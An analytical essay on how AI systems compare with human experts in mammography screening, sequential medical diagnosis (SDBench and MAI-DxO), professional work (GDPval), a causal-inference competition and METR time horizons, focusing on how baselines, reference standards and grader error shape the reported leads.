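The formula can roughly correct for a difference in thresholds even without each reader's results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a later version of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The AI caught 54.1% of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, and the first readers caught 43.7%. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. A reader with the first readers' d' of about 1.5 and the AI's false-positive rate would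 catch about 47%. By that estimate, roughly 3 points of the AI's 10.4-point lead come from a lower threshold and the other 7 from better discrimination. Because the 43.7% combines the results of many readers, the real lead could be a little smaller.

When the team ran the system on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, they had to reset its threshold because the new cases differed from the old ones. An AI system's sensitivity and specificity on stored mammograms may therefore not hold in a working clinic, even if it still distinguishes cancers from normal cases equally well.

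### The Swedish randomised trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in routine screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The analysis included 53,043 women with AI support and 52,872 without, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas.

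| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). On the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, the trial showed only that AI support was not more than 20% worse. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial found no sign of extra false alarms, and an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

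The randomised trial avoids several problems with the earlier comparisons. Random assignment should make the two groups alike, on average, in age, risk and likelihood of returning for the next screen, so losing women to follow-up is unlikely to favour either group. The radiologists were screening real patients, with the usual rate of cancer and the usual consequences. The human baseline was double reading, the standard that Google's system had failed to beat in Britain. Because specificity was the same in both groups, a difference in willingness to recall women cannot explain the gain in sensitivity.

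Randomisation also reveals cancers that the reference standard misses. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 and 93 in the control group. That makes about 420 known cancers with AI and 355 without, although two random groups of almost the same size should have about the same number. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. Most likely, several dozen cancers in the control group were still undetected when follow-up ended. If that group really had 420 cancers, double reading caught about 62% of them, not 73.8%.

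The measured gain of 6.7 points may therefore understate how many more tumours the AI group's radiologists found. Some of the extra diagnoses may not have helped the patient, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The gain in sensitivity appeared for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, so finding harmless tumours is less of a concern here, though still possible.

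The trial compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the 80.5% measures radiologists and software together, including any tendency of the radiologists to defer to the software (automation bias). It does not measure how many cancers the AI would have caught alone, or how much of the gain came from sending riskier mammograms to two readers and how much from marking suspicious areas. Showing that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists would require a group of women whose results depended on the AI alone, which MASAI did not have.

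## Diagnosing difficult cases: physicians with and without reference materials

Diagnosing a patient involves more decisions than reading a mammogram, because the physician must also choose what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Microsoft built a test of this longer process, and in June 2025 it reported that its AI system was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. By October 2026 the reported lead had fallen to a little over twofold. The AI's score had hardly changed, and the main difference was that some of the physicians could now look things up.

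### How the test works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, SDBench, and Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). SDBench uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects these detailed write-ups of real patients for their difficulty and teaching value. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a rare tumour.

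The person or AI taking the test first sees two or three sentences about the patient. They can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what someone asks for. It doesn't answer vague requests, so a physician has to order a specific blood test rather than "blood work". It also doesn't interpret results.

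Physicians and models often ordered tests that the original patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which revealed that the request strayed from the original diagnostic path. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result without disclosing that it was invented. A panel of physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and agreed after discussion that none had revealed the diagnosis.

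A second model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A 4 means the core disease is right and any missing detail would hardly change the treatment. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. Microsoft's own physicians independently graded 112 of the diagnoses, half from the AI and half from people, and disagreed with the judge on five, far too few to explain the AI's lead.

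The evaluation also counts costs. Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a doctor's visit, and prices for medical tests come from a large American health system's 2023 list. The totals are only approximate, but they discourage an AI system from ordering every available scan.

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five physicians. One ranks the most likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks costs and one checks the work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese technology column, retells an example from the later paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5, without the five roles, ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO identified the patient's past stomach surgery and low fruit intake, ordered a vitamin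 C test and diagnosed scurvy.

The five roles lowered the cost more than they raised accuracy. In the 2025 test, OpenAI's o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at $7,850 per case. With the five roles and a budget, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly, at about $2,400 per case. Running several panels side by side raised accuracy to 85.5%, at $7,184 per case. The lead over physicians therefore came mostly from the underlying model. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, draws the same conclusion from the later paper's data.

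### The physicians in 2025 and in 2026

For the first baseline, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and the United Kingdom, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions into a chat window connected to the same gatekeeper that the AI used. To measure the physicians' own ability, the researchers barred them from using search engines, AI models or any other online source of medical information. The published cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer, and some search engines now add AI-written summaries.

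The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, and each completed 36 of them on average. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best physician was right 41% of the time. The AI's published scores cover all 304 cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases does not explain the AI's lead over the physicians.

Working quickly may have lowered the physicians' scores. They had no time limit, but they were instructed to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. At that pace, 36 cases would take about seven hours. Hospital physicians would normally spend far longer on a patient this puzzling.

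*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), published on Microsoft's website, described the result as a success rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". This is accurate but omits that the physicians were all generalists and had nothing to consult.

*Science* published the later version on 22 October 2026. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, it gives two physician scores, one for generalists without materials and one for physicians who could use textbooks and internet search:

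| | Preprint, 2025 | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Primary care physicians and hospital generalists | Primary care physicians and general internists |
| Physicians without materials | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with textbooks and web search | Not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on budget | 83% |
| MAI-DxO's score divided by the physicians' | 4.0 to 4.3 | 3.8 without materials, 2.3 with |

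Press coverage of the *Science* paper omits how many physicians took part, how many cases each attempted, and whether the same people worked with and without reference materials. But it describes the comparison group more precisely than Microsoft's first announcement did. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the tool was more than twice as accurate as "general physicians" on complex cases.

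### How much the materials explain

Physicians scored 19.9% without reference materials in the preprint and 36% with them in the later paper, a rise of about 16 points. About 14 of those points, nearly nine-tenths of the rise, are the difference within the later paper between physicians with materials (36%) and physicians without them (22%). The other 2 points are the difference between the two papers' scores without materials, and reflect everything else that changed, such as the people and possibly the cases.

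The 2-point difference could easily be chance. If some cases are too hard for every physician and others are easy for all of them, the choice of 56 cases alone could move the first score by as much as 10 points either way. The difference could also be the net result of larger changes that partly cancelled out, such as easier cases and less able physicians.

The reference materials may not account for the full 14-point gain in the later test. If the physicians who had them were more experienced than those who didn't, or saw easier cases, that difference explains some of the gain. People who look things up also spend longer on a case, and the extra time may help by itself.

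Physicians may have come across the published answers while searching, the risk that led Nori and colleagues to ban searching in 2025. If this happened in 5% of their attempts, their true score with materials would be about 33% instead of 36%. But physicians at work can also ask colleagues and, increasingly, an AI model, so the 36% may still be below what they achieve in practice.

Banning reference materials made the AI look better by comparison. If materials had added the same 14 points in 2025, the physicians would have scored about 34%, and the AI's 79.9% would have been 2.4 times their score instead of four times. The AI's lead in percentage points would have shrunk proportionally less, from 60 to 46, which is still very large.

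### Rare diseases, generalists and simulated patients

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether Microsoft's system was good only at diagnosing rare conditions. Nori and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. They also did not know whether the system's lead over physicians would hold for everyday illness.

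The later paper partly addresses this with more typical cases from the records of an American emergency department. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly and the physicians 47%. The physicians scored 11 points higher than those who had materials on the journal's cases, and the AI scored 3 points lower than it had on those cases, so the gap shrank from 47 points to 33. Rarity therefore seems to account for some of the AI's lead but not most of it. This estimate is rough because it is unclear from press reports whether the emergency-case physicians could use materials. If they could not, the gap would probably be smaller than 33 points for physicians with materials.

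The emergency cases also help with the worry that a model has memorised the answers. The journal's cases were all published by 2025, so a newer model could have seen some of them in training. A model is less likely to have seen the hospital records, because researchers need approval to use them, yet the AI's score was nearly as high. However, the reference standard is weaker. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe these records as closer in form to discharge summaries, so the "correct" diagnosis is presumably the one reached by the hospital's own doctors, who may sometimes have been wrong.

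Another objection is that generalists do not normally handle the journal's cases alone. IT之家 points out that specialists or teams from several fields would treat such patients, and that the study tested no specialists. Nori and colleagues replied in the preprint that they chose generalists because the cases cover too many fields for any one doctor to master. They called the physician score a first-order approximation and left open whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams.

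Their reply justifies choosing generalists but doesn't support a claim about physicians in general. A cancer specialist would probably do much better than 36% on the cancer cases. But somebody first has to realise that the patient needs a cancer specialist, and in many of these cases that is presumably a large part of the difficulty. A fairer human baseline would be a generalist who can refer the patient to specialists and discuss the results with them. Nobody has published a score for such a team on this test, so it is unknown how much better it would do than a lone generalist.

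The preprint's data could give a first idea of what colleagues might add. The 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses on 56 cases, or about 14 per case. If each physician had an independent 20% chance of being right on every case, at least one of the 14 would be right on 96% of cases. If they all solved the same easy fifth of the cases, pooling their answers would add nothing. The true share of cases that at least one physician got right must lie between these extremes. Even if that share is high, the group would still have to recognise the correct diagnosis.

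Nobody in the test meets a patient. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language, and the file contains findings that other doctors have already noticed and written down. Real patients forget or omit things, or describe them badly. The test's format probably helps the AI, which works entirely in text, while physicians lose what they would learn from seeing and examining someone. The invented test results may also help the AI, if results generated by one language model are easier for another to interpret than for a physician. The check of 508 replies was not designed to detect that.

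Nori and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not show the system works in real care. They argued that it could be especially useful in remote places with few doctors, where a lone generalist is the realistic alternative. Microsoft has since arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

An independent study with a measured physician baseline found a smaller lead. Researchers at Harvard tested OpenAI's older model o1-preview on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. In early emergency cases, the model gave the correct or a very close diagnosis about 67% of the time, compared with 50% to 55% for physicians, as quoted in Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. That is a lead of 12 to 17 points, or about 9 to 13 patients if all 76 were included. Newer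 models would probably do better, so the difference from Microsoft's 33 points may be due as much to the model as to the test. Small panels remain common in this work too. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares its system with groups of four and six physicians.

### Would AI do better without the physician?

By early September 2026, the debate had moved from whether AI can beat physicians at diagnosis to whether physicians should be involved at all. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, with Abe Baker-Butler and Neal Khosla, argued in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, that AI alone would probably do better at medicine's mental work than physicians would, whether or not the physicians used AI. They contended that AI already outperforms physicians on five basic tasks, including getting useful information from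 patients, diagnosing them and managing chronic disease. They also predicted that the gap will widen as AI improves and physicians who depend on it lose their skills. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026) draws on WIRED's reporting to summarise the article and the reaction to it.

John Whyte, the association's chief executive, objected that some of the cited studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some contradicted the article's conclusion. He pointed to a February 2026 study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Whyte sees potential in the tools but wants physicians to lead care. The association had taken the same position in an August framework, which Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

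Robert Wachter criticised the article on his blog but accepted its main premise that AI given well-chosen facts will often beat physicians. He doubted that AI could get those facts from patients, who usually do not know which details matter, and he thought the article undervalued what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) later presented a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler that describes some of the evidence in detail.

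The review covered articles since January 2024 that compared physicians with AI. Like the imaging review by Nagendran and colleagues, it therefore selected for studies with a human baseline, but those baselines differ a great deal in what they measure.

In one study, Google's system AMIE and physicians each interviewed actors playing patients. Expert physicians rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, against 50% for the physicians who did the interviews. For family history, the figures were 50% and 21%. The physicians did the same task as AMIE, so the study has a real human baseline. However, Whyte's point about simulation also applies to this study, and the scores are expert opinions of how well each side asked questions.

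The other study covered 461 visits by real patients, so that objection does not apply. An AI system interviewed each patient online and recommended treatment. A physician who could see the AI's recommendation then saw the patient and made their own recommendation. Overall, the physicians' recommendations were worse, which is direct evidence that a physician can make an AI's advice worse. The study did not measure how physicians perform without AI or whether patients recovered, and the AI did not treat anyone by itself.

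Wachter relied on a University of Oxford study, apparently the one Whyte mentioned, in which AI did much worse when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing someone else's symptoms. One layperson changed "the worst headache" of a patient's life to a "bad headache", which a person in that much pain would be unlikely to do. The criticism is fair, although real patients can also leave out a symptom because they don't see its importance. As both sides describe it, the comparison is between two ways of using AI and includes no physicians' score.

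Some of the reply's other figures describe physicians' mistakes, but nobody tested an AI on the same patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions had prescriptions for drugs considered unsuitable for their age.

| Evidence in the dispute | Physicians measured? | AI measured on the same task? |
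|---|---|---|
| AMIE's interviews with actors | Yes | Yes |
| 461 real patient visits | Only with the AI's advice available | Yes |
| Oxford study of laypeople using AI | No | Yes |
| 12 million wrong diagnoses a year | Yes, as an estimate of errors | No |
| Unsuitable drugs for older people | Yes | No |

Neither of the two studies that measured both AI and physicians compares the health of patients treated by AI alone with that of patients treated by physicians. The article's broadest claim is therefore a forecast, and Emanuel defends it as one, telling critics that he and his co-authors were predicting the situation four years ahead. They also predict that physicians will lose skills. If physicians in 2030 diagnose less well without AI than physicians do today, AI's lead could grow even if AI didn't improve, and only a baseline measured before the decline would reveal the cause.

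## Professional work: judging AI against one expert's product

In Microsoft's test, a judge could check each diagnosis against a published one, but most professional work has no single right answer. Two good lawyers will write different memos on the same question, and a client may be happy with either. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a benchmark without an answer key. An experienced professional compares an AI's product with a person's for the same request and decides which is better.

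### Tasks, professionals and graders

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and journalists. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and, within each, picked the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the duties were digital. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, and the first results come from a public subset of 220, five per occupation.

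The professionals needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted about one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The person who wrote the request apparently also made the product, which took about seven hours on average by the professionals' own estimates. Other experts reviewed each task about five times, and the writers revised it between reviews.

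Graders from the same occupation then reviewed the request and files and ranked the unlabelled products. Each comparison took more than an hour. Every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for 1,980 verdicts per model. The graders could sometimes have guessed which product came from an AI, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

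OpenAI's headline score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Suppose an AI wins 40% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 45%. The AI would score 55%, but the professionals would score 60% by the same rule. Each side could claim to have matched or beaten the other more than half the time, although the professionals won more often. The public leaderboard also gives a score for wins alone, which Epoch AI, a research group, charts by default.

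### Results from September 2025 to April 2026

| Model | Score published | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The first version of the paper said that the best model had matched or beaten experts in "just over half the tasks", although its own figure was 47.6%. A later version corrected this to "just under half". In December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* said that the new model "outperforms industry professionals" at well-specified knowledge work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported further gains. The rise since 2025 is far too large to be chance, but the 1.9-point difference between GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5 could be, because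 a score of 85% on 220 tasks has a margin of error of up to 5 points either way.

OpenAI then stopped including a score against people in its launch tables. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave ratings from GDPval-AA instead. The *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* describes this as Artificial Analysis' own version of the benchmark, which rates models from blind comparisons using the Elo system from chess. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,494. By the usual Elo formula, Sol would win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5. This suggests that Sol would also do better against professionals than GPT-5.5 did, but the ratings do not show by how much.

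The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have no GDPval score of either kind. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 points below Sol, so progress on these tasks has not been entirely steady.

### Which professional did the AI beat?

The human baseline in GDPval is usually one person's product per task. If the professionals were a random sample, a model's win rate would estimate how often it beats a randomly chosen professional on a randomly chosen task. The win rate would not measure how much professionals differ from one another.

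When a model is compared with only one professional's product per task, a 70% win rate could mean two different things. The model might be better than 70% of professionals on every task, in which case an employer could get better work by hiring from the top 30%. Or it might beat every professional on 70% of the tasks and lose to all of them on the rest. Hiring better people would then make no difference, and the employer would need to know which tasks the model does badly. Evaluators could distinguish these cases by collecting products from several professionals for each task.

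Patwardhan and colleagues also report no score for a second professional working from the same request. That score would be a better standard of parity than 50%, because the person who wrote the request knew exactly what they wanted, while a second professional would have only the written instructions, as the model does. If second professionals won or tied 40% of comparisons, GPT-5 was close to their level in 2025, but if they won or tied 60%, even Claude Opus 4.1 was well below it.

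The strict selection, the writer's inside knowledge and the repeated reviews probably make the human products better than a typical professional's work. But the professionals had no real client, and some could earn bonuses for working faster. Overall, the baseline probably favours the humans, though nobody has measured by how much.

Results for a single occupation are much less certain because they are based on five human products. A model with an even chance of winning each task would win at least four of the five about 19% of the time.

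The requests also leave out part of a professional's job. Graders rated 89% of them as well specified, but professionals often have to find out what a client wants. When the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. The paper reports no human products made from the shortened requests, so it is unclear whether professionals would have coped better.

### What disagreement between graders does to the score

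Two human graders who judged the same product had an average agreement score of 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate this score by counting a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracting the difference between the two graders' scores from 1, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. OpenAI's automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, had an average agreement score of 65.7% with human graders.

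The 5-point gap understates how far the automated grader falls short of the human graders. Corrected for the 50% expected from coin tosses, as in Cohen's kappa, agreement is about 42% for human graders and 31% for the automated grader. The automated grader also agreed less with human graders on products from OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own work. OpenAI still recommends human grading.

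The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how often graders are right, as Garland's 30% disagreement rate did for readers of chest films. If one product in each pair is truly better and graders make mistakes independently, a 70.8% agreement rate implies that each grader is right about 82% of the time.

Suppose the human product is truly better in 80% of pairs, and graders recognise the better product 80% of the time. The AI correctly wins 16% of comparisons (0.2 × 0.8) and wins another 16% because graders wrongly prefer its product (0.8 × 0.2). Its win rate is therefore 32% instead of 20%, and half of its wins are grading mistakes. The same calculation applies to a radiologist scored against a faulty reference standard.

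| AI product truly better | AI's win rate if graders are right 80% of the time | AI's win rate if graders are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 32% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

Grading mistakes move results closer to an even split, which helps whichever side is worse. They probably made the AI look better than it was in 2025 and the professionals look better than they were in 2026. If graders are right 80% of the time and ties are ignored, GPT-5's 38.8% corresponds to a true share of about 31%, and GPT-5.2's 70.9% to about 85%.

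Collecting more verdicts narrows the margin of error but does not remove this bias, because the average would still be 32%. Using the majority verdict of three graders on each pair would reduce it. If the graders' mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, and the AI's win rate in the example would fall to 26%.

Another of OpenAI's results fits the 80% assumption. OpenAI showed other graders a sample of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and they preferred GPT-5's product in 23% of them. Graders who are right 80% of the time would have preferred it in about 26%.

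However, a single accuracy figure cannot be right for every model. If graders were right 80% of the time, even a model that never produced the better product would win 20% of comparisons, yet GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Graders must have judged its products more accurately, which fits the finding that they agreed most about the weakest models. GPT-5.5's 84.9% is also above the 80% that such graders would give a model that always produced the better product. Ties may explain the difference, or graders may make fewer mistakes when one product is much better. The correction is therefore most reliable for models close to the professionals' level, where it is also smallest.

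The calculation also assumes that one product is better for everyone. If three in ten clients really would prefer the AI's report, a 30% win rate is correct and graders disagree because their tastes differ. Asking the same graders to judge the same pairs again some weeks later would help distinguish differences in taste from uncertainty, since a grader who reverses their verdict was probably unsure.

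Taste has some influence on the grades, because graders consider style and layout as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), the model won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where layout matters least. The two formats also tend to come from different occupations, so layout may not explain the whole gap.

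### How bad are the losses?

A win rate counts a slightly duller slide deck and a dangerous medical recommendation as the same loss. When the other graders reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often called its product acceptable but weaker than the human one. They called about 29% of the losing products bad or catastrophic, and about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If the sample was typical, GPT-5's product was catastrophic in about one of every 55 comparisons.

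This figure has no human baseline because the team did not report severity ratings for the professionals' products. People also give wrong diagnoses and insult customers, and nobody knows whether these professionals did so more or less often than once in 55 tasks.

Rare catastrophic mistakes can outweigh the savings from using AI. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's work on an average task costs $361. In one scenario, GPT-5 tries the task first, and a professional reviews its product and redoes the task if the product isn't good enough. They estimate that this saves about $55 per task, but they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If the reviewer missed one in ten of GPT-5's catastrophic products, about one in every 550 tasks would end with a catastrophic product being accepted. The savings would be gone if each of these caused an average loss of about $30,000.

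### A statistics competition with known answers

Perrett and colleagues designed an experiment to measure the size of an AI's errors directly. They give GPT-5.2's GDPval score as 74.9%, although OpenAI reported 70.9%, and repeat the unsupported claim that experts score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam, but their experiment doesn't depend on either figure.

The evaluation reused the American Causal Inference Conference's 2016 competition. Entrants had to estimate the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned, so the treated and untreated groups also differed in other ways. The organisers took 58 background variables from a real study and simulated the treatment and the outcome to make 7,700 datasets. They therefore knew the true effect in every dataset and did not need graders.

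Each entrant wrote one script to analyse all the datasets, working from written instructions without seeing the data. Teams of statisticians with doctorates submitted nine entries. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 Codex, OpenAI's programming model, 20 times and ran the resulting scripts:

| Result | Number of scripts |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| Extreme errors | 5 |
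| Clearly worse than the experts, but without extreme errors | 4 |
| Comparable to middle-ranking expert entries | 8 |

No script matched the best experts. The study measures errors in standard deviations of the outcome, and statisticians consider an effect of 0.8 on that scale large. The typical errors of the five extreme scripts were about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion.

The choice of method explains most of the difference between scripts. The eight better scripts all used a ready-made software package. The other nine scripts that ran tried to build a different method from scratch and made mistakes such as weighting the data incorrectly.

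A win rate would not reveal the extreme errors. Suppose each of the eight better scripts beats half of the expert entries and the other 12 beat none, so the model's win rate is 20%. The win rate would still be 20% if those 12 scripts had been only slightly worse than the weakest expert entry.

An average has the opposite problem. The average error of the 17 scripts that ran is about 19 billion standard deviations, almost entirely because of two scripts. Counting how many products fall into each severity band, for both people and AI, is more informative than either figure.

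Scoring only one aspect of performance can hide a failure even when the truth is known. One script produced 95% intervals that contained the true effect about 95% of the time, as they should. But the intervals averaged more than 65 billion standard deviations wide, so they were useless.

### How fair was the competition to the model?

On balance, the nine entries probably overstate the profession's usual performance. The experts chose to enter a public competition in their own specialty, and the organisers wanted each method to be run by someone keen to show it at its best. A typical statistician doing the same job during a working week would probably do worse. However, Perrett and colleagues note that some entrants may instead have submitted a method to expose its weaknesses, which would lower the baseline.

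The comparison of reliability is less fair than the comparison of quality. Perrett and colleagues stress that the experts' results varied far less than the model's. But the experts' results come from nine entries that the teams had presumably tested and corrected, and their failed drafts are not in the data, while the model had one attempt at each script. A fairer test would let the model check its script on made-up data before submitting it. This would have revealed the three scripts that did not run and probably the most absurd results.

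An error of 219 billion standard deviations is also easy to notice. Someone who discarded the scripts that crashed or gave impossible answers might be left with 13, eight of them comparable to middle-ranking entries. The script with an error of about 3 could be more dangerous, because its results might look plausible. Perrett and colleagues reply that people often fail to catch AI mistakes, and give the example of a law firm that filed documents citing invented cases. But an invented case looks like a real one, so the example is better evidence that people miss plausible errors than that they miss absurd ones.

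They also reject the objection that better instructions would have helped the model, arguing that writing them takes the human's expertise. Advice about which statistical method to use does take that expertise, but a general instruction to use tested software and check the output takes much less. On GDPval, a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files and formatting, along with some changes to its tools, raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points.

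The experiment covers only one task and one model. Of the 20 scripts, 40% were comparable to middle-ranking entries, but with so few scripts the 95% interval is wide, at about 19% to 64%. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2. On OpenAI's internal data science tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.5%, but the company's launch table gives no human score for those tasks. Rerunning the 2016 competition with a current model would allow a direct comparison with the same nine expert entries.

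## Task length: comparing AI with the time experts take

GDPval graders compare the quality of two finished products. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses people mainly to measure how long tasks take. It times skilled professionals on software tasks and then works out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. METR calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

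### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task asks for a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the team then fitted this curve:

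probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The value of t comes from the human timings, and h and β are the values that best match the model's results. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

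With logarithms to base 2, one unit is one doubling of task length, and β averaged roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model with that β and a two-hour horizon would have these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

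It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take experts about 24 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that the tasks models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed 50% of the time.

A model with a 50% success rate may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

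### The people and their failed attempts

For tasks longer than about a minute, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Its own staff did the shortest tasks, because the contractors' set-up added several seconds or more to every timing. The 2025 paper counts attempts, not people:

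| | Attempts | Successes | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 558 | 286 | 49% |
| Tasks under a minute | 249 | 236 | 5% |
| All | 807 | 522 | 35% |

An appendix gives a lower count of about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would make the failed or discarded share 38% for longer tasks. The 5% for short tasks is low partly because METR dropped any task that more than one person failed.

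Kwa and colleagues excluded failed attempts from the timings. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. The longer tasks had an average of only three or four successful attempts each. Nobody supplied a usable time for 21 of the 169 tasks (12%), so researchers estimated those lengths from similar tasks or informal test runs. All 21 were among the longer tasks and make up a fifth of that group.

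For seven machine-learning research tasks, people instead had eight hours to score as highly as they could, and their average score became the model's pass mark. They could use AI tools, which may have raised that average.

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an expanded set of 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them, one fewer than before. The share of these long tasks whose length is estimated rose from 57% to 84%. METR still describes its contractors as it did in 2025 and says it timed people on most of the 228 tasks. With this version, it has not published the exact share or a new count of attempts and failures.

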